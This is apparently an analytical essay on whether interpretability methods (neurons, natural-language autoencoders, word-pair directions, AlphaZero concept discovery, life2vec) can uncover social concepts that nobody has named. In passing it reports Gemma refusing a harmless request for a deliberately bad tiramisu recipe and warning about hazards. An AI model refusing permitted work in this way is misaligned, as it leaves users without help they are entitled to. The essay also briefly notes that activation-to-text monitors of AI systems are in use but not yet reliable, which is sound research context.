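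*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. For social research, using neurons would avoid the problem of two autoencoders giving different lists, since a model has only one set of neurons, but someone would still have to describe each neuron in words.

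Another approach skips the list of features and turns a hidden state directly into a written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together, one to describe a hidden state in words and the other to rebuild the state from that description alone. Both copies receive a greater reward the closer the rebuilt state is to the original.

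The descriptions sometimes mention a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. Unlike the dashboard Chen's team built, a written description could in principle mention religion or caste without anyone asking about it.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to break models down completely into understandable parts and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It reports that turning a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already uses monitors based on this approach. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

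Social researchers also need reliable descriptions. The training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the hidden state, not for being true, and the model that writes it starts as a copy of the model under study. If a description calls a user a working-class woman, the hidden state may contain that information, or the describing model may have inferred it from other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main examples with other methods. To check a social attribute such as class, a researcher could change only the clues to the user's class and see whether the description and the studied model's answer both change.

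## Would these methods notice a social concept that has no name?

Methods that build a direction from seed words would probably miss an unnamed concept, because nobody has seed words for it. Clustering or a sparse autoencoder could pick one up, but someone would still have to notice that the cluster or feature meant something. The closest thing to a demonstration comes from chess, where grandmasters seem to have used a program to learn ideas that nobody had put into words.

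### The selection argument

A researcher who studies class first decides that class is worth studying. She then chooses pairs of opposing words, such as *rich* and *poor*, and drops any pairs that don't agree with the others. Finally, she asks people to rate steak and opera from working-class to upper-class, and compares their ratings with the projections. These steps would all miss a concept without a name, because nobody would think to study it, no words would mark its two ends, and no survey would include a scale for it. A high correlation is therefore evidence that the model has learned about class, but it doesn't show what else the model has learned.

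Good results on tests of class, gender and race give no reason to think that a model has or lacks social categories that nobody has named. A model that represents society entirely through categories people already use would do as well on every such test as a model with the same categories and a thousand unnamed ones.

We can ask what share of human concepts a model has, or what share of the model's concepts humans have. Researchers who start from a word always pick a human concept, so they can only answer the first question. Automatic searches start from the model's concepts, but they mostly report what Peng and colleagues call "unknown" concepts, which are usually familiar once found.

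### Many scales, many angles and some surprises

The argument loses some force if the scales cover human concepts broadly. The psychologists behind the 1958 survey chose their 20 scales to "exhaust the semantic space most thoroughly", and Kozlowski and Boutyline found correlations above 0.3 for all 32 scales in their larger set. If those 32 were a random sample of human concepts, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 9% of human concepts would fail the same test. With a failure rate of 9%, 32 successes in a row would be unlikely:

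0.91³² ≈ 0.05

But the scales are familiar contrasts with plenty of opposites to build a direction from, not a random sample. The 360 words also came from the 1958 study, which had picked words whose ratings varied widely on earlier psychological tests, and wide variation raises correlations. The threshold, a correlation of 0.3, is also low. The true failure rate is probably higher than 9%, and even a rate of zero would only show that M contains H.

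The angles between directions are harder to dismiss. The 32 scales form 496 pairs, and the angles between their directions largely follow the survey's correlations, although nobody adjusted the directions to make them match. This agreement would be very surprising if each direction were only an accident of its seed words. It is good evidence that the model relates these concepts to each other much as people do, even if a general sense of good and bad accounts for part of the agreement. But researchers chose all 32 scales, and the model could have any number of other concepts without changing the angles between them.

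Some findings contradicted what researchers expected, such as the association of affluence with femininity in old books, so choosing the concepts doesn't determine the result. But these findings still concern relations between concepts the researchers specified. A surprise can also come from a fault in the measurement, like the unexpected correlations that van Loon and colleagues traced to name frequency.

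A surprise that nobody can explain, such as the shift of *patient* and *expectancy* toward the worker end of the employment direction, is more interesting. An unnamed concept that overlapped with a named one might show up as words in odd places like this, but noise would look the same.

### How much of a model do 32 directions cover?

The 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Kozlowski and Boutyline studied has 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, and the 3-billion-parameter one has 3,072. Thirty-two directions can span at most 32 dimensions:

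32 / 8,192 = 0.4%

32 / 3,072 = 1.0%

The much larger percentages in their paper measure shares of the variation among the 32 chosen directions, not how much of the model those directions cover. In the 70B model, for example, three components account for a third of that variation.

An analyst who relies on the 32 scales could easily miss an unnamed concept. If the concept's direction were unrelated to the scales, only about 0.4% of its squared length would, on average, fall within the space they span. Its cosine with the closest direction in that space would be about √0.004, or 0.06, so a large difference between two groups of people along the unnamed direction would barely show on any of the scales. A real social concept would probably overlap with the scales more than this, because most ways of classifying people involve some judgment of good or bad.

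Dimensions are not equally important, so we can't conclude that 99.6% of the model's knowledge is unexplored. Suppose hidden states had 100 dimensions and 60% of their variance lay along one of them. An analyst who understood that one would have covered 1% of the dimensions but 60% of the variance. Variance is not a good measure of importance either. Hidden states might vary a great deal with the language or layout of a text, while a small difference elsewhere determined the model's answer to a question about a nurse.

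A model could have far more concepts than dimensions. Kozlowski and Boutyline explain that a space with 8,192 dimensions has room for only 8,192 directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. We therefore can't count a model's concepts by counting its dimensions. It is better to ask how much of the model's predictive ability or behavior the named concepts account for.

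### New ideas from a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its internal representations. This is better evidence that learned concepts generally match human ones than anything from language models, which could have learned their concepts from human writing. The match may be limited to chess, since AlphaZero and human players follow the same rules and have the same goal.

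Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. Before each move, the program explores many possible continuations and settles on the best. The researchers compared a continuation it chose with ones it rejected, and looked for a vector *v* that meets this condition at every step *t*:

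v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t)

Here z⁺(t) is the program's internal state after *t* moves of the chosen continuation, and z⁻(t) is its state after *t* moves of a rejected one. The method also minimizes the total size of the numbers in *v*, which makes most of them zero. Nobody has to say what the concept is. The team chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, as these seemed promising.

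The team tested each resulting vector by taking an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, training it on some of those positions and testing it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The team then kept only the vectors they could rebuild more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which eliminated 27.1% of those left. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both stages.

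Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried a set of puzzles based on these concepts unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and tried a new set based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
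| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for that mix of gains and losses, so the improvement is less certain than the paper's figure implies.

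The grandmasters may also have learned something more general than the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the solutions could have prompted the players to look for complicated, unnatural moves. The study had no comparison that could detect this in the grandmasters. It had one for the computer students, and those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on a concept.

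It is also debatable whether the concepts are new. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn exposed the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players have names for provoking a weakness and for sacrificing a queen, but the combination in these positions was new to the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept.

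Other chess studies have found hints of unfamiliar concepts without identifying any. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may hold the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

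*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its examples are about keeping pieces safe and threats from rooks, which any player would recognise. Poupart chose them by hand, and a researcher choosing examples will naturally pass over features that make no sense.

### Words for a model's concepts

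If a model has concepts that people lack, people may need new words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that familiar labels encourage researchers to see what they hoped to find. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give it a new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. A new label would also suit an affluence direction whose rich end consists of perfume and jewels.

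They also tried teaching new words to Gemma, a Google model. They added a word to its vocabulary, used it in prompts and adjusted only that word's embedding until the model gave the answers they wanted. They used two of the words to teach the model human ideas, about the length of an answer and the variety among several answers.

A third word was meant to capture what the model rates as a good answer. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and the team trained the word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when prompts asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 when prompts asked for the opposite. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, the model refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so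 the researchers had learned something from the new word about how the model judges answers. But they had decided in advance to ask about quality, so the word was a new label for a concept they had already specified. To test for an unnamed concept, they could train a word on texts that activate an unexplained feature and ask the model to use the word in sentences.

Hewitt and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that people and machines understand the world differently. They argue that the differences won't disappear as models improve, because systems that surpass people will have concepts people haven't reached, as seems to have happened in chess. This argument is less convincing for social concepts, because a language model learns about society mostly from what people have written.

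Another objection to coining new words is that existing ones are enough, because a long description can convey any concept. Proponents of new words largely accept this, but argue that a short word is easier to use and to combine with others, as *house* is in *courthouse*. The difference between an unspecified and an unnamed concept may therefore be one of time. Rich men practised "vicarious consumption" before Veblen gave it that name, and he explained the phrase in ordinary English.

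### What would play the part of winning?

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a concept is easier to check there than in science or medicine, since one that leads to better moves also leads to more wins. They could also compare the games of AlphaZero, which was clearly better than any person, with a long record of human games.

Research on society has none of these advantages. A description of a class system can't be tested by whether it helps someone win a game. A language model learns to predict text, so a feature may be useful to it because of a stock phrase rather than anything about people. And unlike chess pieces, people may start to behave differently when they learn that they belong to a new category.

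Real outcomes can provide a partial check. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained a model called life2vec on Danish records of work, income and health. Each event becomes a short sentence in an artificial language with 2,043 "words", such as a diagnosis, a job or an income level. The model learns a vector of 280 numbers for each word, much as BERT learns vectors for English words.

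Without definitions of the words, life2vec put all 100 income levels in order and grouped jobs and diagnoses roughly as official classifications do. It then predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was about 11% better than the other methods the team tried.

The model summarises a person's whole record in a single vector to make each prediction. In the paper's 2023 preprint, the team interpreted directions among these vectors by training a probe on a label, such as employed or unemployed, then testing whether moving people along the probe's direction changed the prediction. Moving toward a high income or a managerial job raised the model's estimated chance of survival, while moving toward being male or having a psychiatric diagnosis lowered it. The team chose every label, so this method doesn't interpret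 the other directions in the space.

Some of those directions could represent social types that no official category covers. Savcisens and colleagues see promise in the model's grouping of events that play similar roles in people's lives but belong to different classifications. The entries closest to travel attendants, for example, are travel consultants, the aviation industry and tobacco shops. The tobacco shops may be there because of a connection to airports, or they may be noise, and a reader can't tell which from the map alone.

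The model's success at predicting deaths doesn't show whether it would notice an unnamed social concept either. Life2vec may do better than the other methods because it makes better use of the order and timing of events. It also starts from categories that Danish officials had already named, so anything new would have to be a combination of them. The vectors that summarise people are also specific to each prediction. Those made for predicting death would be very different from those made for predicting where someone will move, so an unfamiliar type of person found in one set might not appear in the other.

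### Hiding a category from the analysts

A direct test would be to give analysts a model that has learned a social category they don't know about and see whether they find it. The organisers could train the model on stories about an invented society that distrusts people born in the rainy season, and make sure the stories never use a word for that group. The organisers would then know the right answer, which nobody does for a real unnamed concept.

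If the organisers planted enough categories, they could estimate how many real concepts a search misses. Suppose they plant 20 and the analysts find 12, or 60%. If the same search turns up 30 real concepts, there may be about 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total, in which case the analysts missed about 20. The estimate assumes that real concepts are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful.

Swinger's team came closest to testing this when their program sorted first names by gender, age and ethnicity without any labels. But the researchers knew those categories well and could recognise them in the results. There seems to be no published test with a social category that the analysts didn't know. An easier way to run one would be to train a model on books printed before 1899, when Veblen published his account of vicarious consumption, and ask people who have never read him to describe what an automatic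 search finds.

### Removing everything that has a name

Researchers could also extend debiasing from gender to every named direction. They could remove the space spanned by the 32 scales from a model's hidden states, then measure how well what remains predicts social outcomes, such as income or votes. No one seems to have published an attempt with a full set of named social directions. The result would be hard to interpret, because familiar concepts that the 32 directions captured badly would remain after the deletion, in the same way that much of the gender information in word embeddings remained after debiasing.

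A better version would use facts about people instead of directions. Researchers would predict an outcome from every attribute they can name and measure, such as age, sex, education and occupation, then test whether adding the model's hidden states improves the prediction. Any improvement would be an upper limit on what unnamed concepts contribute, since some of it would come from named attributes that the researchers measured poorly. Movva's team made a similar comparison with the list of party phrases, but their procedure names every feature before testing it, so it could not measure what unnamed concepts contribute.

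### Teaching people what the model has found

The chess experiment is the only one of these tests that researchers have run in full, and a social version could add the control group it lacked. Suppose an autoencoder feature predicts a speaker's party, but nobody can say what the speeches that activate it have in common. Half of the participants would study speeches that activate the feature strongly or weakly, and the other half would study the same number of random speeches, all labeled by party. Everyone would then guess the party for new speeches chosen because the feature matters in them.

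If the participants who studied the feature did better, people could evidently learn the pattern without a name for it. The organisers would still have to check that the participants hadn't learned something trivial, such as how often speakers mention a particular state. They could also ask the successful participants to describe what they had learned. If the participants' guesses agreed but their descriptions didn't, the feature would be a good candidate for a concept that people can use but have no word for.
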